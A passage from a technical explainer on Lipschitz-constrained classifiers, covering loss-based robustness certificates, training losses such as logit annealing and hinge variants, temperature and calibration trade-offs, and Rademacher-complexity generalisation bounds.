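| 1 | 0.313 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.40 | 1.41 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.49 | 3.54 |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.49 | 7.07 |

The loss cannot fall below zero, so the radius from the loss never exceeds $\ln 2/\sqrt{2} = 0.49$, however confident the network is.

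A higher temperature raises this limit, but the loss still never certifies more than half the margin radius. To see why, write $\varphi(u) = \log(1+e^{-u})$ for the logistic loss. At temperature $T$, the loss is $\varphi(m/T)$ and its Lipschitz constant in the margin is $1/T$, so the certified fall in the margin is

$$T\left[\varphi(0) - \varphi(m/T)\right].$$

Since $\varphi$ is convex with slope $-1/2$ at zero, it lies above its tangent there, so $\varphi(u) \ge \varphi(0) - u/2$. The expression is therefore at most $T \cdot m/(2T) = m/2$, and dividing it by $\sqrt{2}\Lambda$ gives at most half the margin radius. The same proof works for cross-entropy with more classes, because the softened margin is never larger than the ordinary one.

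The next table compares two cases with a margin of 2 and a network constant of 1. In both, the margin gives a certified radius of 1.41. In the ten-class case, the nine other classes have equal scores.

| Temperature | Two classes | Ten classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.40 | none |
| 10 | 0.67 | none |

The certificate shrinks to zero at very low temperatures, where the loss becomes extremely steep. Finlay and Oberman argue that it also does so at very high temperatures, but this is true only for three or more classes. The probabilities then approach $1/K$, so the loss approaches $\ln K$, which is above the threshold. With two classes, the gap to the threshold and the Lipschitz constant shrink at the same rate, and the certified radius approaches half the margin radius.

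The hinge loss does better because it has the same slope all the way from its target margin to zero. Take $\max(0, \gamma - m)$ with target margin $\gamma$. Every error has a loss of at least $\gamma$, and the loss constant is $\sqrt{2}$, so the certified radius is

$$\frac{\gamma - \max(0, \gamma - m)}{\sqrt{2}\Lambda} = \frac{\min(m, \gamma)}{\sqrt{2}\Lambda}.$$

This radius equals the full margin radius for margins up to $\gamma$ and stays constant for larger margins. Finlay and Oberman avoid this limit by using the negative margin as the loss in their derivation, with a threshold of 0, which makes the two certificates identical.

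Cross-entropy gives a small certificate because the bound uses the loss's steepest slope everywhere and ignores information in the loss value. With two classes, the loss value determines the margin exactly, as $m = -\log(e^{\ell}-1)$, so the margin certificate can be applied. With more classes, the same formula gives the softened margin, which also yields a valid certificate, though usually a smaller one than the margin itself would give.

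### A small loss gradient is not a certificate

The Lipschitz constant of the loss in the input is the largest gradient over all inputs. It is tempting to measure the gradient at the data instead and to call a network robust if the gradient is small. For cross-entropy with two classes, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *On Connections between Regularizations for Improving DNN Robustness*, show that the length of the gradient is

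$$\|\nabla_x \ell\| = (1-p_y)\,\nu ,$$

where $\nu$ is the slope of the score difference at that input. The gradient can be small because $\nu$ is small, which helps robustness, or because the network is confident, which on its own does not.

If a linear classifier's margin falls by 1 per unit of distance, an input with margin 1 is at distance 1 from the nearest error. The gradient of the logistic loss at that input has length 0.27. Multiplying all scores by 10 leaves the predictions and the distance to the nearest error unchanged, but shrinks the gradient at the input to 0.00045, about 590 times less. If the loss kept rising at that rate, an attack would have to move the input a distance of about 1,500 to reach the threshold of $\ln 2$. A distance of 1 is still enough, because the loss gets much steeper on the way to the boundary. With the hinge loss, the gradient is exactly zero at every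 example beyond the target margin, however large the network constant is.

Adding the local curvature doesn't solve the problem. Guo and colleagues approximate the loss by a quadratic function at the input and derive a formula for the distance at which it reaches $\ln 2$. They present the result as a formal guarantee for networks that are linear near the input, but the formula overestimates the distance even for a classifier that is linear everywhere. With $\nu = 1$, it gives 2.34 at margin 2 and 174 at margin 10, where the true distances are 2 and 10. The curvature of cross-entropy at a confident prediction is as misleading as its gradient, because both increase towards the boundary.

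A valid certificate based on the gradient has to include the largest possible error of the linear approximation. Finlay and Oberman call this error $\omega(\varepsilon)$ for perturbations of length up to $\varepsilon$, and take the maximum over all inputs. The prediction is safe within $\varepsilon$ if

$$\ell(x) + \varepsilon\,\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_* + \omega(\varepsilon) \le \ell_0 .$$

For the classifier with scores multiplied by 10, the smoothness constant of the logistic loss gives $\omega(\varepsilon) \le 12.5\,\varepsilon^2$, which certifies a radius of 0.235. The Lipschitz constant of the loss alone certifies a radius of 0.069. In a ReLU network, the gradient can jump at a kink, so the loss's smoothness does not imply such a quadratic bound.

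Small gradients can also make a network look robust in tests, since many attacks search for errors by following the gradient of the loss. Defensive distillation, for example, trains a network at a high temperature and then uses it at temperature 1, which makes the scores large and the loss nearly flat at the data. As Khan and colleagues recount, its developers claimed that it cut the success rate of attacks to 0.5%, but a later attack that targeted the margin succeeded on every input.

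### Penalties on gradients and sampled slopes

Many training methods nevertheless penalise large gradients. Finlay and Oberman add a multiple of $\|\nabla_x\ell\|_*^2$ to the loss. For smooth networks, they show that this approximates training against an attacker who is penalised in proportion to the squared length of the perturbation. To avoid differentiating twice, they estimate the gradient's length from the change in the loss over a short step. They trained a network on the large ImageNet data set in 33 hours on four consumer graphics processors.

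A penalty on the gradient of cross-entropy has little effect on confident examples. In Guo and colleagues' two-class analysis, this penalty is $(1-p_y)^2\nu^2$, while a penalty on curvature corresponds to $p_y(1-p_y)\nu^2$. At $p_y = 0.99$, the coefficients of $\nu^2$ are 0.0001 and 0.0099. Training can therefore reduce either penalty by raising confidence instead of making the scores less sensitive. Hein and Andriushchenko's cross-Lipschitz penalty applies directly to the slopes of the score differences, so it doesn't vanish as confidence grows.

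With more than two classes, the gradient of the loss also misses some directions in which the class scores can change. Finlay and colleagues note that, by the chain rule, this gradient equals the network's derivative multiplied by $p - e_y$. If an incorrect class has almost no probability at an input, a penalty on the gradient hardly depends on how fast that class's score can rise, even though a perturbation might make it the predicted class.

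Finlay and colleagues train on perturbed images, penalise the largest loss gradient in each training batch, and add a layer that limits the scores. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, this cut the largest loss gradient on the test set from 85 to 9.2. The median distance at which their attack succeeded rose from 0.09 to 0.56, while clean error stayed around 4%. These results are good evidence that the method makes attacks harder, but they don't certify robustness. The largest gradient at a finite set of inputs is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, and the upper bounds from multiplying weight norms were at least $10^{12}$ for their networks. Even if 9.2 were the true constant, the loss-based certificate could not exceed $\ln 2/9.2 = 0.075$.

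Fitting a statistical distribution to sampled gradients gives a better estimate of the maximum. Finlay and Oberman do this for both the Lipschitz constant and $\omega(\varepsilon)$, and they describe the resulting radii as heuristic. Luo and colleagues say the same of CLEVER, an earlier method of this kind. An estimate that is usually close to the true constant can still be too low for a particular input, so these radii are not guaranteed.

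Khan and colleagues sample slopes between pairs of points instead of gradients. They create a neighbour for every training example by adding Gaussian noise, and penalise the network if the distance between the two outputs exceeds $L$ times the distance between the inputs. This avoids the problem of confident predictions because the penalty applies to the network's internal representation, not to the loss. On MNIST's handwritten digits, their best model kept 52.9% accuracy under a standard attack, while the models trained without the penalty almost completely failed. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that the actual constant will be higher than $L$ and call the robustness empirical.

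The actual constant can be much larger than the sampled slopes, because random noise rarely points in the direction that the network stretches most. The MNIST network maps 784 pixels to 16 numbers. If it is roughly linear near an input, the typical (root-mean-square) slope in a random direction ranges from 1/28 of the largest slope, if the network stretches only one direction, to 1/7, if it stretches 16 directions equally. A penalty that brings the typical slope down to $L$ could leave a constant of up to $28L$, and a certified radius computed from $L$ could be up to 28 times too large.

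## Which training losses give the highest certified accuracy?

No loss gives the highest certified accuracy at every radius. In controlled comparisons, the best recent loss improves on plain cross-entropy by one to three percentage points, whereas a badly chosen temperature can lower certified accuracy by tens of points.

### The constraint limits the scale of the scores

1-Lipschitz networks can have complicated decision boundaries, despite their reputation for low accuracy. If a network $g$ has constant $\Lambda$, then $g/\Lambda$ is 1-Lipschitz and predicts the same class as $g$ at every input. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) makes this argument and illustrates it with a 1-Lipschitz network trained on CIFAR-100 with random labels, which reached 99.96% accuracy. Rescaling doesn't improve robustness, however, because it leaves every certified radius the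 same.

The constraint does limit the size of the scores. Suppose two inputs with different labels lie a distance $D$ apart. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the difference between the two classes' scores can change by at most $\sqrt{2}D$ from one input to the other, so the two margins add up to at most $\sqrt{2}D$. If $D = 1$, the largest margin the network can give both inputs is 0.71, which certifies a radius of 0.5. With two classes, cross-entropy at this margin is 0.40 and the true class has a probability of only 0.67. These values would usually suggest a badly fitted network, but no classifier could be more robust at both points.

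Over such small margins, cross-entropy at the default temperature of 1 is almost linear in the margin, with a slope that shrinks only from 0.50 at margin 0 to 0.33 at margin 0.71. Widening the margin of an easy example therefore lowers the average loss nearly as much as correcting a mistake does. As a result, training widens the margins of easy examples while leaving hard ones misclassified, and so without a certificate. Béthune and colleagues partly blame the default temperature for the poor accuracy that other papers report for 1-Lipschitz networks.

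The opposite problem arises when the scores are large relative to the temperature. At margin 3, the slope of the two-class loss is only 0.05, so training does little to widen the margin further. In a 1-Lipschitz network, a margin of 3 certifies a radius of 2.1, but with a network constant of 32 it certifies only 0.066, which is below the smallest radius in most published comparisons (36/255, or 0.14). Some researchers have concluded that cross-entropy fails to increase the margin. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites this view as the motivation for earlier changes to the loss.

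A default setting can produce either of the two problems, depending on details such as the units of the input. For example, a network that is 1-Lipschitz for pixel values from 0 to 255 has a Lipschitz constant of 255 when the same pixels are scaled from 0 to 1.

### Temperature trades accuracy against robustness

Dividing the scores of a 1-Lipschitz network by $T$ gives a network with constant $1/T$, so training a 1-Lipschitz network at temperature $T$ is the same problem as training at temperature 1 with a network constant of $1/T$. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) trained a network based on ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the constant fixed at different values. The table gives averages over three runs. AutoAttack is a standard collection of attacks, used here with perturbations of length up to 0.5. The last column is the average confidence of the predictions minus their accuracy.

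| Network constant | Equivalent $T$ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Under AutoAttack at 0.5 | Confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% | −23.0 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% | −13.5 |
| 16 | 0.063 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% | −3.2 |
| 32 | 0.031 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% | +1.5 |
| 128 | 0.008 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% | +5.5 |

Raising the constant from 1 to 4 increases both clean and certified accuracy, so there is not yet a trade-off between them at this network's default temperature. Most of the network's correct predictions at that temperature are certified (55.9 out of 63.1), but it misclassifies too many inputs. Above 4, clean accuracy keeps rising but certified accuracy falls.

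The collapse in certified accuracy at a Lipschitz constant of 128 probably overstates the loss of robustness. About a third of the images withstand AutoAttack at more than three times the radius at which almost none can be certified. Surviving an attack doesn't prove robustness, but 128 is only an upper bound on how fast the network's scores can change, and they may change much more slowly near most images.

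*DP-SGD Without Clipping*, the private-training paper, contains a similar comparison. Raising the temperature from $T = 0.22$ to $T = 5.40$ lowered clean accuracy from 44.4% to 32.5% and raised certified accuracy at 16/255 from 0.8% to 19.7%. Private training adds noise to every update, which lowers all of these accuracies, but the trade-off is in the same direction as in the table above. The useful range of temperatures is very different from the one in that table, so a good temperature for one network and training method may be useless for another.

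Other losses have parameters that work like temperature. On CIFAR-10, Béthune and colleagues trained small 1-Lipschitz convolutional networks with 0.4 million parameters, using cross-entropy, the hinge loss and a hinge loss with an added linear term. They traded clean accuracy against robust accuracy by changing each loss's parameters, and could raise one only by lowering the other. With settings that favoured clean accuracy, the networks reached 88.2% on the validation set without residual connections or batch normalisation.

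The two ends of this curve correspond to the two limits of temperature. As $T$ falls towards zero, the minimiser of the loss approaches the highest possible accuracy on the training data. For large $T$, consider two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$ and a single 1-Lipschitz score $f$, whose absolute value is then the certified radius. Expanding the loss gives

$$\log\left(1+e^{-yf/T}\right) \approx \log 2 - \frac{yf}{2T},$$

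so minimising it amounts to maximising the average of $yf$. This is the average certified radius, with errors counted as negative. If the classes are equally common, its maximum is half the Wasserstein distance between their inputs.

Béthune and colleagues prove that the classifier with the highest average radius can have an error arbitrarily close to 50%, even if the classes don't overlap. For example, twenty points could lie on a line at 0, 1, 2, ..., 19, with alternating classes and slightly more weight on the two end points than on the rest. A zigzag score that alternates between 0.5 and −0.5 classifies every point correctly with radius 0.5. But a score that falls steadily from left to right has a slightly higher average of $yf$, because it gains more at the two end points. This score is the unique optimum up to an added constant, and even with the best constant it misclassifies 9 of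 the 20 points.

### How the losses treat points that already have a certificate

From the margin certificate, a prediction is correct and certified at radius $\varepsilon$ if the margin exceeds $\gamma = \sqrt{2}\Lambda\varepsilon$. Improving it further doesn't raise certified accuracy at that radius, so a loss aimed at this measure should stop rewarding larger margins soon after $\gamma$. The simplest such loss is the hinge with a target margin,

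$$\max(0, \gamma - m).$$

The hinge loss is flat for every point whose margin exceeds the target and has the same slope for all others. Its drawback is that training stops increasing a point's margin once it reaches the target, so a test point with a slightly smaller margin has no certificate at the required radius.

In Lipschitz-margin training, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama instead subtract $\gamma$ from the true class's score and apply cross-entropy:

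$$-\log \frac{e^{z_y-\gamma}}{e^{z_y-\gamma}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{z_j}} .$$

This loss is at least $\ln 2$ on every point whose margin is at most $\gamma$, so dividing its average by $\ln 2$ gives an upper bound on the share of points without a certificate at $\varepsilon$. If the architecture does not fix the network's Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$, $\gamma$ changes with it during training, and training can also lower the loss by reducing $\Lambda$. But for a 1-Lipschitz network and the usual test radii, subtracting $\gamma$ has little effect. A radius of 36/255 requires $\gamma = 0.2$. With two classes and a margin of 0.4, subtracting this lowers the probability of the true class only from 0.60 to 0.55.

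Prach and Lampert added a temperature in 2022. Brau and colleagues write their loss as

$$T \cdot \text{cross-entropy}\left(\frac{z-\gamma e_y}{T},\, y\right),$$

where $e_y$ is again the one-hot label. Like the rescaled cross-entropy without an offset, it has a loss constant of $\sqrt{2}$ at every temperature. Any effect on certified accuracy must therefore come from where the loss bends, which the offset controls, and from how sharply it bends, which the temperature controls. At very low temperatures the loss approaches the hinge with target $\gamma$, and at very high ones it approaches a linear function, as in the twenty-point example. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature helps certified accuracy at larger radii but costs more clean accuracy.

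The hinge loss with a linear term combines the two extremes directly. For a single score it is

$$-yf + \alpha\max(0, \gamma - yf).$$

The slope has size $1+\alpha$ below the target and stays at size 1 beyond it. With $\alpha = 10$, one point below the target counts as much as eleven points beyond it. Training continues to widen the margins of certified points, but only where this does little to reduce the margins of other points. The linear term is the Wasserstein objective from above. It has no lower limit, so this loss is useful only if the network's Lipschitz constant is bounded.

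Certificate regularisation, which Singla and co-workers introduced for 1-Lipschitz networks, subtracts $\mu\max(0,m)$ from cross-entropy, where $m$ is the margin and $\mu$ is a weight. The term therefore affects only correct predictions. With two classes and $\mu = 0.5$, the magnitude of the loss's slope jumps from 0.5 to 1 as the margin rises past zero, so a point just on the wrong side of the boundary has half the influence of one just on the right side. Lai and colleagues also object that the term's gradient grows without limit as the true class's probability approaches 1. This is true of the gradient with respect to the probability, but the slope with respect to the margin always has magnitude $\mu$. The more serious problem is that this slope never declines, so training keeps pushing up the margins of the easiest points, which competes with raising the margins of the rest.

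Two further methods change what the true class competes with. GloRo adds an artificial class with score

$$z_\bot = \max_{j\neq c} z_j + \sqrt{2}\Lambda\varepsilon ,$$

where $c$ is the predicted class, and applies ordinary cross-entropy to the enlarged set of classes. The artificial class wins exactly when the prediction has no certificate at $\varepsilon$. As with Lipschitz-margin training, a certified point continues to influence training, and its influence fades as the margin grows.

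Efficient margin maximisation, known as EMMA, replaces the single offset with one that depends on the example and the rival class:

$$-\log\frac{e^{z_y}}{e^{z_y}+\sum_{j\neq y}e^{z_j+a_j(x)}} .$$

Brau and colleagues explain that this loss encourages a large radius against the closest rival class, rather than against all classes equally. Take ten classes with a score of 1 for the true class, 0.8 for the runner-up and 0 for the other eight. Adding an offset of 0.6 to every rival's score leaves the runner-up with 22% of the rivals' part of the gradient, the same as with no offset. Adding it only to the runner-up's score raises that share to 34%. A point with a comfortable lead over every rival still has some gradient, but a larger share of it comes from the comparison with the runner-up, which determines the point's radius.

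Logit annealing, the 2025 loss of Lai and colleagues, multiplies Prach and Lampert's loss by a factor that shrinks for confident predictions:

$$-T(1-p_y)^{\beta}\log p_y, \qquad p = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{z-\gamma e_y}{T}\right).$$

They argue that a Lipschitz network has limited capacity, so training should not use it on points with large margins. They support this with a theorem that the average margin loss on the training data can't fall far below the test error if the class of networks has low capacity. The theorem doesn't rule out large margins when the test error is low. The limit of $\sqrt{2}D$ on the sum of two margins is a more direct reason, since it holds for any 1-Lipschitz network, however accurate it is.

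The next table compares the slopes of these losses for two classes and a 1-Lipschitz network. The target radius is 108/255, which requires a margin of 0.6. The last row uses the published default settings of logit annealing, $T = 0.75$, $\gamma = 2$ and $\beta = 5$.

| Loss | Wrong ($m=-0.3$) | Correct, no certificate ($m=0.3$) | Certified ($m=0.9$) | Certified ($m=1.5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
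| Lipschitz-margin training | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.29 |
| Offset 0.6 and $T=0.1$ | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Hinge with target 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Hinge plus linear term, $\alpha=10$ (divided by 11) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Cross-entropy with certificate regularisation, $\mu=0.5$ | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Logit annealing | 1.31 | 1.23 | 0.84 | 0.31 |

The Lipschitz constants of these losses don't predict how steep they are at certified points. Plain cross-entropy, the version with an offset and low temperature, and the hinge all have a constant of $\sqrt{2}$ in the scores, but at a certified point with margin 0.9 their slopes in the margin are 0.29, 0.05 and 0 respectively. Logit annealing has a higher constant, 1.86 for $\beta = 5$, because its slope in the margin, $(1-p_y)^\beta(1-p_y-\beta p_y\log p_y)$, peaks at 1.31.

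At its published settings, logit annealing also keeps widening margins well past the test radii. At a margin of 0.9, the loss still has about two thirds of the slope it has at a misclassified point, and the slope only becomes negligible at margins between 1 and 2. The offset of 2 corresponds to a radius of 1.41 in a 1-Lipschitz network, ten times the smallest test radius.

### Experiments that change only the loss

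Lai and colleagues trained the same small 1-Lipschitz network with plain cross-entropy and with logit annealing on three data sets, including Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Data set | Loss | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 77.5% | 62.1% | 44.8% | 29.2% |
| | Logit annealing | 76.9% | 63.4% | 47.2% | 32.6% |
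| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 48.5% | 34.1% | 22.6% | 14.4% |
| | Logit annealing | 48.6% | 35.4% | 24.5% | 16.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 38.0% | 26.3% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| | Logit annealing | 39.4% | 28.1% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

Certified accuracy rose by 1.2 to 3.4 points, while clean accuracy changed little on the two CIFAR sets and rose on Tiny-ImageNet. Lai and colleagues say that the loss is more effective on larger data sets. This holds for clean accuracy and for certified accuracy at 36/255. At 108/255, however, CIFAR-10 had the largest gain in points, and the relative gain was about 12% on all three data sets.

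Logit annealing has a smaller advantage over certificate regularisation. With three types of orthogonal layer on CIFAR-100, switching to logit annealing raised certified accuracy by 0.4 to 0.7 points at radius 36/255 and by 0.3 to 0.7 points at 108/255. On the same dataset, certificate regularisation raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.275, but it also raised the variance from 0.073 to 0.100, as expected from a loss that keeps rewarding the easiest examples. Logit annealing reached a median of 0.284 with a variance of 0.080.

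It is doubtful that the annealing factor causes these gains. Varying its strength $\beta$ from 1 to 7 on CIFAR-100 changed certified accuracy at 36/255 by only 0.2 points, and accuracy at 108/255 fell from 17.2% to 16.1% as $\beta$ increased. The experiments don't include $\beta = 0$, which would give Prach and Lampert's loss. The effect is probably weak because the offset is so large. For these small networks it was $2\sqrt{2}$, so at a margin of 0.8 the probability $p_y$ in the formula is at most 0.06 and the factor $(1-p_y)^5$ is at least 0.72. In the paper's histogram of training margins, no point exceeds 2.

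The comparison also favours logit annealing because Lai and colleagues tuned its temperature, offset and annealing strength, while plain cross-entropy had no parameters to tune. Temperature alone can change certified accuracy considerably, so cross-entropy with a well-chosen temperature and offset might close most of the gap.

In the larger network, BRONet, the new loss mostly traded certified accuracy at larger radii for certified accuracy at smaller ones. On CIFAR-10, the medium-sized version gained 0.8 points at 36/255 and lost 2.0 at 108/255, falling from 42.7% to 40.7%. The large version gained 0.4 and lost 0.5 at the same radii.

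### Using calibration to choose the temperature

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence should be correct. The last column of the first table shows that the network is underconfident when its constant is small and overconfident when it is large. Chiron and colleagues use this to set the constant automatically. After each pass through the training data, their method finds the temperature $T^*$ that gives the lowest cross-entropy on held-out images, then divides the network constant by $T^*$. The constant therefore falls when the network is overconfident ($T^* > 1$) and rises when it is underconfident. On CIFAR-10 the constant settled near 35, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to results within 3% of each other.

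The search for the constant has to happen during training. For a finished 1-Lipschitz network, multiplying the scores by 1.85, not by 35, gave the best calibration. Training with a constant of 1.85 would not give a calibrated network, because a larger constant lets the network learn sharper distinctions and changes its accuracy.

Calibration is a sensible way to choose the constant for reliable probabilities, but it doesn't maximise certified accuracy. The calibrated CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of about 87%. Its certified accuracy at 36/255 was 34.5% in the paper's main results and 25.8% in the ablation, for what appears to be the same configuration. Both are far below the 62.1% achieved with a constant of 4. In the ablation, cutting the training set from 50,000 images to 10,000 raised certified accuracy to 37.6%, because the calibrated constant fell from 35 to 16.

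Adding an offset to the loss makes the method more useful for certification. With an offset of 3, the network had 76.9% clean and 63.1% certified accuracy, close to the results with a fixed constant of 4, but its probabilities were much better calibrated. Its average calibration error was 1.2 points, compared with 13.5 for the fixed constant.

### Gains from the loss, the architecture and extra data

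The strongest results combine several changes. Lai and colleagues start from LiResNet, an earlier Lipschitz network, and report enough intermediate results to separate the effects of most of the changes. They add training images generated by diffusion models: 4 million for CIFAR-10, 1 million for CIFAR-100 and 2 million for ImageNet. The main architectural change in their network, BRONet, is an orthogonal layer that reflects its input across a learned subspace. Each table cell gives certified accuracy at perturbation radii of 36/255 and then 108/255.

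| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 69.8% / 42.9% | 40.2% / 19.2% | 35.3% / 16.9% |
| with generated images | 78.1% / 53.1% | 48.4% / 26.5% | 38.4% / 18.9% |
| and logit annealing | 78.1% / 54.2% | 48.9% / 27.6% | 39.4% / 20.6% |
| and BRONet's architecture | 78.3% / 54.5% | 49.1% / 27.2% | 40.7% / 21.6% |

On the CIFAR sets, generated images account for nearly all the improvement, although the step that adds them also includes small changes to other training settings. The new loss, logit annealing, adds at most 1.1 points on these sets, and the architecture changes the results by less than half a point. On ImageNet the contributions are more even. Without generated images, logit annealing adds 1.3 points at 36/255 and 1.8 at 108/255, more than either architectural change.

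Generated images appear to raise certified accuracy less than real ones do. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement on CIFAR-10 in which each doubling of the training set raised certified accuracy by about 5%. Adding 4 million generated images to the original 50,000 is more than six doublings, but certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 rose by only 8 points.

The type of Lipschitz layer matters about as much as the loss. Lai and colleagues put seven kinds of convolutional layer into the same overall design, with the same loss and generated data, and certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%. The comparison isn't entirely even, because some layers needed so much memory that their networks had to be shallower. LipNeXt, which Hu, Hu and Fredrikson presented in 2026, scales to much larger networks, with billions of parameters. According to Brau and colleagues,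 it replaces learned convolutions with a fixed shift of the image between orthogonal matrices, which the optimiser keeps orthogonal at every step. These changes concern the architecture and optimiser, and it remains unclear which loss would suit such a network best.

The ranking also depends on the radius. Without generated images, the large BRONet with logit annealing has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255 in Lai and colleagues' comparison, at 70.6%. At 108/255 it reaches 42.5%, while AOL, a 2022 network by Prach and Lampert, reaches 49.0%. AOL's clean accuracy is 71.6%, ten points lower than BRONet's. Prach and Lampert introduced their loss together with this network, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of AOL's strength at large radii comes from the loss and how much from the layers.

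Certified accuracy can also understate how robust a network is. For the medium-sized BRONet on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 40.4% at a radius of 108/255, while accuracy under AutoAttack was 62.6%. The true share of robust and correct predictions lies between the two. This 22-point gap is much larger than any difference between the losses, so a tighter certificate could matter more than a better loss at this radius.

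All of these figures assume a valid bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, which is not guaranteed in practice. Many implementations compute spectral norms with the power method, which approaches the true value from below. If it stops early, the constant is too small and every certified radius is too large. Brau and colleagues recount a demonstration against GloRo's reference code in which the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at radius 1.58, although an even larger share had adversarial examples within that distance. Lai and colleagues found that the iteration used in LOT, a popular orthogonal layer, can fail to converge to an orthogonal matrix. Low-precision arithmetic, which LipNeXt uses to save computation, is another source of error. Unlike the power method, methods such as Gram iteration approach the spectral norm from above, so stopping early makes the certified radius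 too small instead of too large.

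## How does the constant enter generalisation bounds based on model complexity?

The loss's Lipschitz constant multiplies a measure of how many different patterns the classifier could fit. The resulting bounds can be informative for linear classifiers, but for deep networks of ordinary size they are almost always vacuous, meaning they permit an error rate of 100%.

### Rademacher complexity and the standard bound

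A classifier chosen because it does well on the training data may owe some of its success to chance, and a richer class of classifiers offers more opportunities for this. Rademacher complexity measures the richness of a class $F$ of real-valued functions on a sample $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$\mathfrak{R}_S(F) = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon \sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \epsilon_i f(x_i),$$

where each $\epsilon_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. It is the average score that the class achieves at matching random signs. A single function has complexity 0, and a class that can produce every pattern of $\pm1$ on the sample has complexity 1.

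Random signs appear because of a comparison with a second sample of the same size. If both samples come from the same distribution, exchanging the $i$th example of one with the $i$th example of the other changes nothing on average, but it flips the sign of their difference in loss. The largest expected gap between the two samples is therefore at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses. In the form that Lei and colleagues use, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every classifier in the class satisfies

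$$\text{expected loss} \;\le\; \text{training loss} + 2\,\mathfrak{R}_S(\ell\circ F) + 3B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} ,$$

where $\ell\circ F$ is the class of losses that the classifiers produce and $B$ is the largest possible loss. The bound holds for all classifiers at once, so it also covers the one that training selects.

### The contraction lemma

The complexity of the losses is awkward to calculate, and the contraction lemma replaces it with that of the scores. Suppose first that the classifier has a single score and that the loss has Lipschitz constant $L$ in this score. Then

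$$\mathfrak{R}_S(\ell\circ F) \le L\,\mathfrak{R}_S(F).$$

The proof treats one example at a time. Fix all signs except $\epsilon_1$, and let $A(f)$ be the part of the sum that comes from the other examples. Averaging over the two values of $\epsilon_1$ gives

$$\tfrac12\sup_{f,f'}\big[\ell(f(x_1))-\ell(f'(x_1))+A(f)+A(f')\big] \le \tfrac12\sup_{f,f'}\big[L\,|f(x_1)-f'(x_1)|+A(f)+A(f')\big].$$

Exchanging $f$ and $f'$ leaves $A(f)+A(f')$ unchanged, so we can drop the absolute value. This leaves the average over $\epsilon_1$ of $\sup_f[\epsilon_1 L f(x_1)+A(f)]$, with $L$ times the score in place of the loss. Repeating the step for the other examples proves the lemma.

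With several classes, the loss depends on a whole vector of scores $h(x) = (h_1(x), \dots, h_K(x))$. Maurer's vector version of the lemma, from 2016, covers losses with constant $L$ in the Euclidean norm:

$$\mathbb{E}\sup_h\sum_i \epsilon_i\,\ell_i(h(x_i)) \le \sqrt2\,L\;\mathbb{E}\sup_h\sum_i\sum_{j=1}^K \epsilon_{ij}\,h_j(x_i).$$

Each class now has its own random sign for each example. The proof follows the same steps, but the Lipschitz condition gives the length of a vector $v = h(x_1) - h'(x_1)$ instead of an absolute value. Khintchine's inequality bounds this length by $\sqrt2$ times the average of $|\sum_j\epsilon_jv_j|$, which introduces the new signs and the factor $\sqrt2$. Lemire Paquin and colleagues note that the factor is unnecessary with a single score, because the scalar lemma applies.

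### A worked example with ten classes

Consider linear scores $Wx$, with inputs of length at most $M$ and a weight matrix whose entries, read as one long vector, have length at most $R$. For fixed signs, the best $W$ points in the same direction as the signed sum of the inputs. The double sum on the right of Maurer's inequality is therefore $R$ times the length of that sum, which on average is at most $M\sqrt{Kn}$. Dividing by $n$ gives a complexity of at most $RM\sqrt{K/n}$, and the middle term of the bound becomes

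$$2\sqrt2\,L\,RM\sqrt{K/n},$$

as Lemire Paquin and colleagues also state. The number of input dimensions does not appear.

With $RM = 10$, ten classes and 50,000 examples, the term is $0.4L$. That is 0.57 for cross-entropy, where $L = \sqrt2$, and 3.79 for the Weston-Watkins hinge summed over the nine incorrect classes, where $L = \sqrt{90}$.

Most of this difference comes from scale. When all scores are equal, the Weston-Watkins hinge is 9 and cross-entropy is $\ln 10 = 2.30$, so the same gap is smaller relative to the hinge loss.

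| Scale | Cross-entropy | Weston-Watkins | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses as usually defined | 0.57 | 3.79 | 6.7 |
| Each loss at least 1 on every error | 0.82 | 3.79 | 4.6 |
| As a share of the loss at equal scores | 0.25 | 0.42 | 1.7 |
| Weston-Watkins averaged over rivals | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.7 |

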